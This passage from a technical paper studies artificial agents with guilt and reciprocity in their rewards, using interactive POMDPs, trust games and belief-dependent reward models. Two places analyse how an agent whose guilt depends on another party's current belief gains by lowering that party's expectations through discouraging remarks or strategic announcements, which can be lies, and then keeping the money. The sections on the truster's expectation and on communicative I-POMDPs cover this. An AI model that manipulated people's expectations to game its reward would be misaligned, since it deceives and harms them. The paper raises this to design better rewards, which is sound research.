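Once the designer has the right expectation, the reward function has to compute the disappointment for each possible outcome and then average, using the probabilities in Tᵢ. Averaging the payoffs first can change the agent's choice, as an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg shows. Ann chooses between a safe option that pays Bob 5 and a gamble that pays him 0 or 12 with equal probability. She has no money at stake. If Bob is sure she will gamble, he expects 6. The gamble then disappoints him by 6 half of the time, or 3 on average, and the safe option disappoints him by 1, so a guilt-averse Ann plays safe. If her reward instead compared Bob's expectation with the average payoff of each option, the shortfall would be 0 for the gamble and 1 for the safe option, and she would gamble.

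An I-POMDP adds up rewards step by step, but simple guilt depends on j's total payoff at the end of the interaction. Suppose a truster expects 4 units over three rounds and receives 2, then 0, then 2. She has no reason to be disappointed overall. But if the reward compared each round with a third of her expected total, the trustee would receive a guilt penalty of 4θ/3 for the second round, and nothing in the third round would cancel it. The physical state therefore has to include a running total of j's payoffs, and the guilt term should apply only at the end.

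### The trust game with four types of truster

The trust game takes two moves, and each agent waits while the other chooses. The trustee sees whether the truster plays In, but not which of four types she is. The types have an α of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and he initially thinks they are equally likely. All four types care only about money. His guilt sensitivity is 1.8, so if she plays In, his reward is 2 for Share and 4 − 1.8 × 2α = 4 − 3.6α for Keep.

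| α | Truster's expected payoff from In | Truster's choice | Trustee's reward for Keep | Probability before she moves | Probability after In |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Out | 3.28 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Out | 2.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | In | 1.84 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | In | 1.12 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Before any observation, the mean of α is 0.5. At that mean Keep is worth 2.2 and Share is worth 2, so a trustee who learned nothing from the truster's choice would keep the money. The I-POMDP belief update requires him to solve the decision problem of each truster type. Out pays the truster 1, so only the types with α above 0.5 choose In. When he sees In, he rules out the other two types, and the mean of α rises to 0.7. Keep is now worth 1.48, so he shares. He can infer trust from In without a special rule, using the same update he already uses to predict her behaviour.

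The result depends on how reliably the trustee thinks the truster acts on her interests. Gmytrasiewicz describes a softer model of j, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(λU), where U is the action's expected utility and λ measures how consistently j picks the better action. At λ = 0, the truster chooses at random, so In carries no information and the trustee keeps the money. At λ = 1, the mean of α after In is about 0.55 and Keep is worth 2.02, so he still keeps the money, but only narrowly. At λ = 2, the mean is about 0.59 and Keep is worth 1.87, so he shares.

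He may also suspect that j has no expectations to disappoint. Subintentional models have no beliefs, so e(mⱼ) is undefined for them, and the obvious choice is to set guilt to zero. Let w be the probability he gives to a machine that flips a coin between In and Out, with the rest divided equally among the four types. Half of the types also choose In, so seeing In leaves w unchanged. Keep is worth 4 against the machine and 1.48 on average against the trusters, so he keeps the money if w is above about 0.21. In this example, a modest doubt about whether j has expectations is therefore enough to stop guilt from changing his choice.

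All four trusters are wrong about him, since he is certain to share after In. In a psychological equilibrium, α would have to be 1. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2016), in *Incomplete-Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, also allowed players to differ in their beliefs about each other, because experimenters draw subjects at random from a population, but they still solved for equilibria. An I-POMDP doesn't require j's beliefs to be correct, so an agent can feel guilty about disappointing an inaccurate expectation.

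Dropping equilibrium also avoids the problem of games that have no equilibrium. Bjorndahl and colleagues require players to act as they intended. In one of their examples, a player wants to surprise an opponent who always knows the player's type. The opponent expects whatever the player intends, so the player would rather do something else. In a finitely nested I-POMDP, the opponent's model of the player stops at some level, and the player chooses the best response to the resulting prediction.

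### Value functions over j's beliefs

The trustee's expected reward for Keep is Σ b(α)(4 − 3.6α), where b(α) is the probability he assigns to each type α. As in any I-POMDP, this expected reward is linear in his own belief b.

If the reward is a curved function of α, a trustee's expected reward is still a sum weighted by his probabilities, but his average estimate of α is no longer enough to calculate it. In the 2024 trust-game study by Attanasi and colleagues, guilt grows with the square of disappointment, which would make Keep worth 4 − θ(2α)². Suppose θ is 0.85, and one trustee is sure that α is 0.75 while another thinks that 0.55 and 0.95 are equally likely. Keep is worth 2.09 to the first and 1.95 to the second, so only the second shares, even though their average estimates of α are the same.

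With a finite number of states, a planner can store the value of each conditional plan as a vector with one number per state. The same method works for four types of truster, with one number per type. Before the truster moves, the plan to share after In is worth 1, 1, 2 and 2 against the four types, in order of increasing α. The plan to keep after In is worth 1, 1, 1.84 and 1.12. When the types are equally likely, the averages are 1.5 and 1.24, so sharing is the better plan.

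If α may be any number between 0 and 1, each list becomes a function of α. The value of the plan to keep after In is 1 for every α below 0.5, jumps to 2.2 just above that point, then falls steadily to 0.4 at α = 1. The trustee's belief becomes a probability density, and an integral replaces the sum. The proof by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi covers this case because it represents each plan by a bounded function on interactive states. Value is piecewise linear in i's belief, even though the function for a single plan can bend or jump as j's belief changes.

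A trustee who cares only about money faces the same continuum but can sort all trusters into two groups and store one number for each. Planning to keep the money after In earns him 1 when α is below 0.5 and 4 when it is above. With guilt, trusters who choose In still differ in how much guilt he feels for keeping the money, so no finite number of groups with one value each would give the exact expected reward for every belief he might hold.

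### When j held the expectation

Battigalli and Dufwenberg measure disappointment against what j expected before play began, but an interactive state contains j's current belief. In the four-type example, the two beliefs are the same because the truster learns nothing between choosing In and hearing the trustee's decision. In longer interactions they can differ, and a designer has to choose which one the reward uses.

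Using the truster's current belief gives the trustee a perverse incentive to lower her expectations. Suppose he can say something discouraging after she has gone in but before he decides. If this lowers her α from 0.8 to 0.3, the value of Keep rises from 1.12 to 2.92. That is 0.92 more than he would get by sharing, so he would give up as much as 0.92 in reward for the chance to make the remark. She would end up with 0 instead of 2. He doesn't have to be programmed to do this, because lowering her expectations is one way to maximise his total reward. The assumption of model non-manipulability doesn't prevent it, because it only stops him from changing her belief directly, and he can still influence her belief through what he says.

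If the reward uses her initial expectation, Keep stays at 1.12 whatever he says, and the remark gains him nothing. But then the state has to store that expectation. Suppose the remark lowers α to 0.3 for both types that chose In. They now have the same belief and frame, so they are the same type, and the interactive state no longer shows that one had expected 1.2 and the other 1.6. Knowing j's type is enough for i to predict what j will do next, but i also needs j's initial expectation to judge how far it has let j down.

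A designer can solve this by attaching j's initial expected payoff to j's frame as a label. Frames never change, so the existing belief update will carry the label forward. After the discouraging remark, Keep is still worth 1.84 against one type and 1.12 against the other. However, the label enlarges the state space. With four possible initial values of α and four current ones, there may be 16 combinations to track instead of 4.

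The initial expectation isn't always the right one either. If the daughter messages her father at noon that she will be busy, he has time to make other plans for the evening. If the reward depended on what he expected that morning, the warning would not reduce her guilt, and she would have one less reason to send it. In their 2009 paper, Battigalli and Dufwenberg made a similar objection to the original theory of psychological games, which allows only initial beliefs. A reasonable compromise would be to use what j expected at the last moment when j could still have chosen differently. The warning at noon would then reduce the daughter's guilt, but a remark made after In would not reduce the trustee's.

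The order of steps in an algorithm can determine whether guilt depends on beliefs from before or after an update, and this choice can go unnoticed. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, built learning agents that play the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but either can catch a hare alone. In one version, each hunter gets 40 if both hunt the stag and 20 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 30. After each game, an agent updates its estimate of what its partner expects, then uses the updated estimate to compute its guilt. This is an own-belief reward because it depends on the agent's estimate instead of the partner's actual belief.

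An example shows why the order matters. Agent i is sure that j will hunt the stag, and thinks j is 90% confident that i will join in. By this estimate, j expects 0.9 × 40 = 36. If i hunts a hare instead, j gets 0, so i has let j down by 36. But the update moves i's estimate of j's confidence towards what i has just done. If the new evidence has a weight of 0.5, the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.45, so i's defection halves its own guilt by reducing the disappointment that enters its reward to 18.

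Guilt still encouraged cooperation in their experiments. On a small grid where both agents started near the hares, self-interested learners soon settled on hunting hares, while guilt-averse learners came to hunt the stag together, and did so faster than inequity-averse learners. But low expectations can remove this effect. Nguyen and colleagues showed that, however sensitive the agents are to guilt, it can rule out the equilibrium in which both hunt hares only if each agent thinks the other expects more than that equilibrium's payoff, which is 20 in this version.

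### Caring about beliefs and caring about their effects

An agent may also live up to another's expectations for purely selfish reasons. Suppose the trust game lasts two rounds, and the truster's α in the second round is 0.8 if the trustee shared in the first and 0.2 if he did not. A trustee who cares only about money can share now and keep everything later, for a total of 2 + 4 = 6. If he keeps everything now, she will stay out in the second round, and his total will be 4 + 1 = 5. He therefore shares in the first round, as a guilt-averse trustee would, but he values her good opinion only because it brings her back for the second.

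The two differ in the second round. Her belief can't influence any later choice, so the selfish trustee keeps the money. A guilt-averse trustee with θ = 1.8 compares her payoff with what she expected at the start of that round, which makes Keep worth only 1.12 to him, so he shares again. To tell whether an agent has guilt in its reward or is only protecting its reputation, an observer should therefore look at decisions after which j has no more choices to make.

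In the communicative I-POMDP, beliefs matter only for their effects. Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari (2019) introduced the model in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions* by adding messages to the I-POMDP framework, and Gmytrasiewicz developed it further in 2020. A message changes the other agent's beliefs but not the physical world. The reward depends on the physical state, on actions and on the messages an agent sends, since sending them may reduce the reward, but not on any agent's beliefs. In Gmytrasiewicz's words, beliefs acquire value "because they enable beneficial physical actions".

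The 2020 paper illustrates this with a cooperative tiger game. Two agents do best by opening the prize door together, and each hears the growl from the correct side only 60% of the time. Without messages, an agent needs seven growls from the same side to become 94% sure where the tiger is. If the agents also exchange honest reports of their beliefs, each report can be as informative as another growl, so four growls and three messages are enough. The messages help because they let the agents open the door three steps earlier and make them less likely to open different doors. Once no door remains to open, another message has no value. An agent with this kind of reward has no reason to apologise or correct a false impression when no later action depends on it.

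To give such an agent guilt, a designer has to put j's model back into the reward function. It then matters even more which expectation the reward uses, because the trustee can lower α just by talking, and agents in this framework can lie. For a listener who doesn't model the speaker, Gmytrasiewicz suggests a weighted average of the old belief and the message. If a truster with an α of 0.8 used this rule and gave a weight of 0.625 to an announcement that the trustee will certainly keep the money, her α would fall to 0.3.

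A truster who does model the trustee must judge whether his announcement is sincere, and if his reward depends on her current belief, the answer depends on how she reacts. If she believes him, her α falls and keeping the money becomes his best choice, which makes the announcement true. If she ignores it, her α stays at 0.8 and he shares, which makes it false. In a communicative I-POMDP, the nesting ends with a listener who takes messages literally, and this favours the outcome in which she believes him. A trustee who expects such a listener makes the announcement and keeps the money, so a truster who foresees this is right to believe him. If his reward instead depends on what she expected when she chose In, he gains nothing from the announcement, and he shares.

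## Reciprocity and rewards on the agent's own beliefs

Simple guilt fits into an I-POMDP because agent i can work out its guilt towards each possible type of agent j and then take the average. Reciprocity is harder because it multiplies two quantities, i's kindness to j and j's kindness to i. If i is unsure of j's type, both may vary with the type, and the result can depend on whether i multiplies before averaging or afterwards. Write t for a type of j, b(t) for the probability i gives it, and a for i's action. The two versions are

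Type-by-type reciprocity = Σ b(t) Kᵢ(a, t) Kⱼ(t)

Overall reciprocity = [Σ b(t) Kᵢ(a, t)] × [Σ b(t) Kⱼ(t)]

where Kᵢ(a, t) is the kindness of a towards type t and Kⱼ(t) is that type's kindness to i. An I-POMDP can represent type-by-type reciprocity but not overall reciprocity.

### Multiplying before or after averaging

Suppose agent j has altered a spreadsheet that agent i was working on, and i thinks j is equally likely to have meant to repair it or to spoil it. Agent j's kindness is 1 if j meant well and −1 if j meant harm. Agent i can stay silent, which gives j 0, or ask their manager to look into it. The manager will find out what j intended and give j a bonus of 2 for meaning well or a fine of 2 for meaning harm. The equitable payoff is halfway between j's payoffs from i's two options, so it is 1 for a well-meaning j and −1 for an ill-meaning one. Asking is therefore kind to a well-meaning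 j and unkind to an ill-meaning one, and staying silent is the reverse.

| | If j meant well | If j meant harm | Type-by-type reciprocity | Overall reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j's kindness | 1 | −1 | – | – |
| i's kindness if it asks | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| i's kindness if it stays silent | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If i asks, both products are 1, so their average is 1. But each agent's average kindness is 0, so the product of the averages is 0. Suppose the time and effort of asking reduce i's reward by 0.5, and i's reciprocity weight Y is 1. With type-by-type reciprocity, asking is worth 0.5 and silence is worth −1, so i asks. With overall reciprocity, asking is worth −0.5 and silence is worth 0, so i says nothing. The difference between the two versions is the covariance of the two kindnesses, which is positive when i's action tends to be kind to the types that were kind to i.

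Type-by-type reciprocity is a legal I-POMDP reward because it gives each interactive state a number:

Rᵢ(s, mⱼ, a) = πᵢ(s, a) + Y Kᵢ(mⱼ, a) Kⱼ(mⱼ)

Agent j's kindness depends on what j believed when it acted, so a designer may have to attach the kindness to j's frame as a label, as with the expectations that guilt depends on.

No reward on interactive states can reproduce overall reciprocity. Asking has an overall reciprocity of 1 whether i is certain that j meant well or certain that j meant harm. The reward would therefore have to be 1 in both states, so its average under a 50:50 belief would also be 1, whereas overall reciprocity is 0 there. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that a utility that depends on j's beliefs can always be turned into one that depends on i's own beliefs, by taking i's expectation of it. The spreadsheet example shows that the reverse isn't always possible.

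### Why the trust game hides the difference

In the trust game, the trustee's kindness is 1 for sharing and −1 for keeping, whichever type of truster he faces. It can therefore be moved outside the sum, so both versions reduce to his kindness multiplied by the truster's average kindness. If he thinks after In that α is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, her kindness is 0.9 or 0.7, which averages 0.8, so sharing has a reciprocity of 0.8 under either version.

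The two versions give different results if trusters differ in what they gain from the trustee's choice. Suppose one type has an α of 1 and will keep whatever she receives. Another type has an α of 0, chose In purely as a gift, and will pass on anything she gets back to a stranger. Their kindness is 0.5 and 1.5, respectively. Sharing is kind to the first type, but it doesn't change what the second type ends up with, so the trustee's kindness to her is 0. If the types are equally likely, sharing has a type-by-type reciprocity of 0.25 and an overall reciprocity of 0.5. The trustee shares when Y is above 4 under the type-by-type version and above 2 under the overall version.

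A similar difference can arise if j moves again after i and i doesn't know how strongly j reciprocates. The effect of i's action on j's payoff then depends on what j does next. *Mechanism Design and Intentions* (Bierbrauer and Netzer, 2016) studies how to design rules for people who reciprocate kindness, including cases where the designer doesn't know how much weight they give to kindness.

### Which version describes reciprocity better

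Type-by-type reciprocity suits an agent that wants kind people to do well and unkind people to do badly. Such an agent has good reason to ask the manager to investigate, since either answer leads to the right result. The utility function that Battigalli and colleagues use for reciprocity has this form, with j's payoff in place of i's kindness. It contains j's actual kindness, and i averages over whatever it doesn't know. They point out that when a utility function leaves out i's own beliefs about outcomes, the usual properties of expected utility hold. The agent then has no reason to abandon an earlier plan and never needs to randomise.

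The case for overall reciprocity comes from the definition of kindness. Agent j's kindness depends on the payoff j expects to give i, and i's kindness likewise depends on the payoff i expects to give j, which is already an average over j's types. In the spreadsheet example, i expects j to get 0 on average from either an investigation or silence, so neither choice is kind or unkind. This version treats reciprocity as an attitude towards j as i currently sees j, and an agent that has no idea whether j meant well has no grounds for gratitude or resentment.

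Overall reciprocity can also make i prefer not to know something. Let p be the probability that j meant well. Asking is worth (2p − 1)² − 0.5 and silence is worth −(2p − 1)². At p = 0.5, i stays silent and gets 0. If a witness who is right 75% of the time tells i what j intended, p becomes either 0.75 or 0.25, and i's best option is worth −0.25 in both cases. A hint that j meant well makes i want to return the kindness, and a hint that j meant harm makes i want to retaliate. Acting on either urge lowers i's reward, and so does ignoring it. Agent i would therefore give up as much as 0.25 to avoid hearing the witness. It would want to hear a witness who was always right, because asking would then be worth 0.5. With type-by-type reciprocity, asking is worth 0.5 whatever p is, so i has no reason to seek or avoid the witness.

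Experiments show that knowing about intentions affects reciprocity. In *Reciprocity with stochastic loss*, Chan and Wolk (2023) ran a gift exchange in which part of a gift could be lost at random before it reached the recipient. Recipients reciprocated more when they learned how much the giver had sent than when they learned only how much had arrived. This result is consistent with both versions because a return gift benefits the original giver by the same amount whatever the giver intended. Distinguishing the versions would require an experiment with a response that helps well-meaning givers and hurts the others, like the investigation in the spreadsheet example.

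### POMDPs with rewards on beliefs

Overall reciprocity requires a model whose reward can be any function of i's belief. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) introduced such a model for a single agent, the ρ-POMDP. A ρ-POMDP replaces the reward R(s, a) with a function ρ(b, a) and leaves the rest of the POMDP unchanged. An ordinary POMDP is the special case in which ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a).

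Araya-López and colleagues wanted to describe tasks such as surveillance, where the aim is to know something. An agent looking for a hidden object can locate it without ever seeing it, by checking every place but one. A reward based on the current state and action can't reflect this success. A designer could include the agent's whole history in the state, but this would create far too many states. Araya-López and colleagues also consider the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a well-defined problem should need only ordinary rewards. They reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, especially when they don't yet know what they will find.

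A typical reward for knowledge is negative entropy, log₂|S| + Σ b(s) log₂ b(s), where |S| is the number of states. It is 0 when all states are equally likely and highest when the agent is certain of the state. Like most rewards for being well informed, it is convex in the belief. Araya-López and colleagues proved that if the reward ρ is convex, the value function is also convex for any number of moves.

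The difficult part of the proof is the expected future value, Σ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′), because both the probability of an observation and the updated belief b′ depend on b. The proof handles this by using the updated belief before it is normalized to sum to 1. This unnormalized belief is a linear function of b, and its entries sum to Pr(o | a, b). The product Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) is therefore V, rescaled to apply to unnormalized beliefs, evaluated at a linear function of b. This rescaling preserves convexity, as do summing over observations, adding a convex reward, and taking the maximum over actions.

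If ρ is piecewise linear, the standard exact algorithms still work but must compare more plans. A planner can approximate a curved convex reward from below with a set of tangents. For example, the tangents to (2p − 1)² at p = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are never more than 0.0625 below the curve. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of that size in every reward changes the total value by at most 0.625, and using more tangents would reduce this error. The approximation works even for negative entropy, whose slope is infinite where a probability reaches 0.

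Convexity also guarantees that free information can't reduce i's expected value. The beliefs i might hold after an observation average to its current belief, and the average of a convex function at several points is never below its value at their average. The unwelcome witness shows that under overall reciprocity, free information can reduce i's expected value.

### When the reward isn't convex

In the spreadsheet example, overall reciprocity is (2p − 1)² for asking, which is convex, and −(2p − 1)² for silence, which is concave. The value with one move left is the higher of (2p − 1)² − 0.5 and −(2p − 1)². It falls from 0.5 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 0.25, rises to 0 at p = 0.5, falls to −0.25 at p = 0.75, and rises to 0.5 at p = 1. The value function is not convex, because it has a peak at p = 0.5.

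The same test works for any product of two linear functions of belief. If i's belief changes steadily in one direction, the two functions change at constant rates u and v, and the second derivative of their product is 2uv. The product is therefore convex in that direction if u and v have the same sign, and concave if they have opposite signs. There is only one direction to check with two types, but with three or more there are many, and the product is convex in some and concave in others unless one function is constant or the two always change in proportion. Overall reciprocity is therefore generally neither convex nor concave.

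This rules out many solvers, including the tangent method and newer approaches such as *Convex Is Back* (2025), which uses the convexity of the value function to guide deep reinforcement learning. In *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions* (2018), Fehr, Buffet and colleagues proposed relying on a weaker property, Lipschitz continuity. A function of belief is Lipschitz if its values at any two beliefs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those beliefs. The value at one belief then gives upper and lower limits on the value at every other belief, and the limits are tightest nearby. A planner can compute values at selected beliefs until the limits at its starting belief are close enough together. Any product of two linear functions of a belief over finitely many types is Lipschitz, so the method covers overall reciprocity.

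Fehr and colleagues proved that a Lipschitz reward gives a Lipschitz value function for any finite number of moves, but their Lipschitz constant grows quickly with that number. If i faced decisions like the spreadsheet one repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.95, their formula would give a constant of about 14,000 for ten moves, and each further move would nearly double it. For an unlimited number of moves, their constant is finite only if the discount factor is below 0.5, which would make i too impatient for most purposes.

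The experiments used a three-by-three grid and a discount factor of 0.95. One reward function rewarded the agent for not knowing which column it was in. With guaranteed constants, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was 13.74 after ten minutes. Another version started with a small guessed constant and doubled it whenever something went wrong. It reduced the gap to 0.1 in four seconds, but without a guarantee that its bounds were correct.

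Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, solved the problem of the growing constant. Molloy's proof uses the same unscaled beliefs as the convexity proof and gives a finite constant for every discount factor below 1. For the repeated spreadsheet decision, the constant is at most 100, however many moves there are.

Molloy also used a three-by-three grid and a discount factor of 0.95. One agent was rewarded for staying uncertain about its column, and its best guess was right in about 37 of 100 steps, close to chance. An agent with the opposite reward was right in about 99 steps, and one that moved at random was right in about 84. The limits narrowed steadily as the search went on, but Molloy has not yet proved that they always stay correct at the starting belief, or established how close the resulting plans are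 to the best possible.

Some rewards aren't even Lipschitz. For example, a museum's tracking system might earn a reward only when it is more than 90% sure where a visitor is, so the reward jumps at that point. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) handles these rewards with a tree search that simulates possible futures and places no restrictions on ρ. Molloy notes that sampling methods like this one don't yet offer strong guarantees about a plan's quality after limited computation.

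### Anxiety, surprise and disappointment

Agent i may also care about its own expectations. Battigalli and colleagues model anxiety as a dislike of variance in one's future payoff. They define surprise, the opposite of disappointment, as the amount by which a payoff exceeds what the agent expected. The table shows how rewards for these motives vary with i's belief about its payoff, when i's expectation is the average payoff under that belief.

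| Motive | Reward | Shape in i's own belief |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of anxiety | Minus the variance | Convex |
| Enjoyment of suspense | Plus the variance | Concave |
| Dislike of disappointment | Minus the average shortfall | Neither, in general |
| Enjoyment of surprise | Plus the average excess | Neither, in general |

If i will receive 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, the variance is 100p(1 − p). This is concave in p, with a maximum of 25 at p = 0.5 and a value of 0 when i is certain, so its negative is convex. A patient whose anxiety about a diagnosis is a dislike of this variance would always accept a free test result. Such a dislike alone therefore can't explain why some people would rather not know. Someone who enjoys suspense, however, might avoid hearing a result early.

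Average disappointment is neither convex nor concave in general. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 0, it is 10p(1 − p), which is concave. But concavity fails in an example where i usually receives 5. If i has a 10% chance of receiving 0 instead, it expects 4.5, and if it has a 10% chance of receiving 10 instead, it expects 5.5. Its average disappointment is 0.45 under either belief. Under the belief halfway between them, i has a 5% chance of receiving 0 and a 5% chance of receiving 10, and its average disappointment is only 0.25, whereas a concave function would be at least 0.45 there. Average surprise always equals average disappointment, because the amounts above and below a mean balance out, so the two cancel if i likes surprise exactly as much as it dislikes disappointment.

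These motives can also make i's plans inconsistent over time when its future payoff depends on its own later choices. Suppose i will choose tomorrow between a safe 5 and a gamble that pays 0 or 12 with equal probability. The gamble has a mean of 6 and a variance of 36. If i's anxiety today costs 0.05 for each unit of variance, planning to gamble is worth 6 − 1.8 = 4.2, so i plans to play safe. By tomorrow the anxious wait is over, and i prefers the gamble because 6 is more than 5. If i foresees this today, it will be anxious anyway. Battigalli and colleagues note that utilities that are non-linear in an agent's own beliefs typically produce such inconsistencies. A ρ-POMDP avoids them when the belief concerns a fact that i can't control, such as whether it has an illness. It doesn't cover today's anxiety about tomorrow's gamble, because ρ depends on i's current belief and action but not on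 what i plans to do later.

Disappointment has the same difficulty. It compares a result with an earlier expectation, so a reward ρ(b, a, b′) on the beliefs before and after an action suits it better than one on a single belief. The tree search in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* allows rewards of this form. For longer delays, a designer could store i's initial expectation in the state, as with j's expectation in simple guilt, which would make the reward linear in i's current belief. But unlike j's expectation, which comes from j's model, i's expectation depends on the plan that i is still working out. The designer would have to find a plan that produces the expectation used to evaluate it, and value iteration doesn't do this.

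### Own-belief rewards with several agents

A few researchers have used such rewards with more than one agent. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, study guilt-averse agents in stag hunts, but these agents learn by trial and error and don't plan with a probability distribution over their partner's possible beliefs. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (Rossi, Tcheukam and Tembine, 2017) lets payoffs depend on beliefs in games where players respond to the distribution of states and actions across a population. Its main examples concern empathy, which it represents by adding a weighted sum of the other players' payoffs to a player's own. Fehr and colleagues hoped to extend their method to games between two opponents with hidden information, but their theorems cover only one agent, as do Molloy's 2026 results. None of these works shows how to plan with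 a non-linear reward on nested beliefs, as overall reciprocity would require.

The single-agent results carry over if j can only ever have a finite number of types and i has already worked out what each would do. If the state also records j's last action, i faces a ρ-POMDP whose hidden state is the interactive state, so the theorems about convex and Lipschitz rewards apply. But j's beliefs usually change as it makes observations, and j may have infinitely many possible types.

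If j also has a reward that depends on its own beliefs, i has to solve j's ρ-POMDP to predict what j will do. If i solves it only approximately and two of j's actions are almost equally good, a tiny error in their values can make i predict the wrong one. That mistake may change i's reward by much more than the original error.

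## How many levels of nesting the reward needs

Agent i can feel guilt only if its model of agent j contains an expectation that i could disappoint. Whether it does depends on i's level, because i's models of j are at least one level below i. A level-0 agent treats other agents as noise. Its reward can include altruism or inequity aversion, which depend only on payoffs, but not a motive that depends on j's beliefs.

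### Counting the levels

A level-1 trustee models the truster as a level-0 agent, whose α is a constant in her frame. He can be unsure what the constant is, learn about it from her choices and feel guilty about disappointing her, but in his model she never revises it. If her α is 0.8 and he has kept the money nine times in a row, the model predicts that she will be just as disappointed the tenth time as the first.

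A truster who learns from experience has to consider more than one kind of trustee. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be a machine that shares 90% of the time or one that shares 10% of the time, so her α is 0.5. After he keeps the money once, the probability she gives the first machine falls to 0.1 and her α falls to 0.18. She doesn't credit the trustee with beliefs or aims, but she is still a level-1 agent because subintentional machines count as level-0 models. A trustee who feels guilty towards her must therefore be at level 2.

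A designer could avoid the extra level by treating the trustee's tendency to share as a hidden part of the physical state, which a level-0 truster can learn about. But the physical state would then contain a simple model of the trustee, so this lowers the level number more than it reduces the amount of modelling.

Reciprocity needs the same levels as simple guilt. The kindness of In is 1.5 − α, so a level-1 trustee can respond to it when the truster's α is constant, and a level-2 trustee can respond to it when the truster learns.

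Guilt from blame needs more levels, because it depends on what j thinks i intended. A trustee can intend to let the truster down only if he has some idea of what she expects. A truster who can revise her expectation is at level 1, and the trustee who models her is at level 2. A truster who judges that trustee's intention has to model him, so she is at level 3, and a trustee who cares about her judgement is at level 4. If the expectation at the start of this chain is a constant, each level falls by one.

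| Motive | Minimum level if the expectation is a constant | Minimum level if j can revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, inequity aversion | 0 | 0 |
| Simple guilt | 1 | 2 |
| Reciprocity | 1 | 2 |
| Guilt from blame | 3 | 4 |

Guilt from blame needs one fewer level if everybody knows α, for instance because an experimenter has announced it. Blame then depends only on how likely the trustee thought the truster was to go in. A trustee who can learn how likely she is to go in is at level 1, a truster who judges him is at level 2, and a trustee who cares about her judgement is at level 3.

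The levels in the last column equal the orders of belief that i needs under Battigalli and Dufwenberg's definitions, which are second order for simple guilt and fourth order for guilt from blame. Level and order are equal because the innermost belief is about an action, and an agent needs to be at level 1 to learn about another agent's actions. A level-0 agent can learn about physical facts, so for these the level is one less than the order. For example, a student who is afraid of guessing wrongly in front of a classmate who knows the answer needs only level 1, while one who is afraid of disappointing a classmate who expected a good attempt needs level 2.

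All these minimums assume that j's own motives don't involve beliefs. If j feels guilt too, i needs to be one level above j to recognise it. For example, a truster at level 2 may feel guilty about disappointing a trustee who counted on her going in, and only a trustee at level 3 or higher can take her guilt into account.

### Guilt towards someone who expects a simpler agent

A level-2 trustee feels guilty about disappointing a level-1 truster, who expects to meet a level-0 trustee. The truster may think the trustee will share because he is generous, dislikes inequality or chooses at random, but not because he would feel guilty, since a level-0 trustee's reward doesn't depend on her beliefs. Similarly, a level-2 daughter can model her father as thinking she will call because she enjoys their talks, but not because she knows he is waiting.

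The trust game shows how much this matters. Each agent assumes the other is exactly one level below itself. Suppose a level-1 truster thinks the trustee is an altruist with probability p and will otherwise keep the money, so her α is p. The real trustee has guilt sensitivity θ = 1.5, so he shares if he thinks α is above 2/3. In the table, the trustee's rows show what he would do after In. The last column replaces guilt with reciprocity of weight Y = 1.2, so he shares if he thinks α is below 2/3.

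| Agent | Guilt, p = 0.6 | Guilt, p = 0.8 | Reciprocity, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 truster | α = 0.6, In | α = 0.8, In | α = 0.6, In |
| Level-2 trustee | Keep | Share | Share |
| Level-3 truster | α = 0, Out | α = 1, In | α = 1, In |
| Level-4 trustee | Keep | Share | Keep |
| Level-5 truster | α = 0, Out | α = 1, In | α = 0, Out |
| Level-6 trustee | Keep | Share | Share |

When p is 0.8, the level-2 trustee shares, and a level-3 truster predicts this with certainty. More levels change only the strength of the trustee's guilt. Keeping is worth 1.6 to the level-2 trustee, who thinks the truster expects 1.6 units, but only 1 to the level-4 trustee, who thinks she expects 2.

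When p is 0.6, Keep is worth 2.2 to the level-2 trustee, so he keeps the money. The level-1 truster, who expected 1.2, gets nothing. A level-3 truster foresees this and stays out. The trustee's guilt sensitivity is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from an assumption about altruists, even though he is not an altruist. That assumption determines whether agents cooperate at every higher level, so adding levels doesn't reduce its influence.

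With a reciprocity reward, behaviour never settles as levels are added. The level-2 trustee shares because the truster was kind to take a risk. A level-3 truster expects him to share, which makes In less kind, so a level-4 trustee keeps the money and a level-5 truster stays out. If she chose In anyway, it would have a kindness of 1.5 under the formula, and a level-6 trustee would share. The pattern repeats every four levels, so a designer who chose level 4 would get the opposite behaviour from one who chose level 6.

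The cycle can stop if the trustee chooses less consistently. Suppose the trustee follows the exp(λU) rule with λ = 1, and trusters know this. The level-2 trustee then shares with probability 0.54, the level-4 trustee with probability 0.58, and the probability settles at about 0.56 as the level rises.

### Comparison with psychological equilibrium

A psychological equilibrium has no levels. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) defines it by two conditions: no player can gain by changing strategy while beliefs stay the same, and beliefs of every order match the strategies the players follow. Each player is certain of the others' strategies, certain that the others are right about that player's own strategy, and so on.

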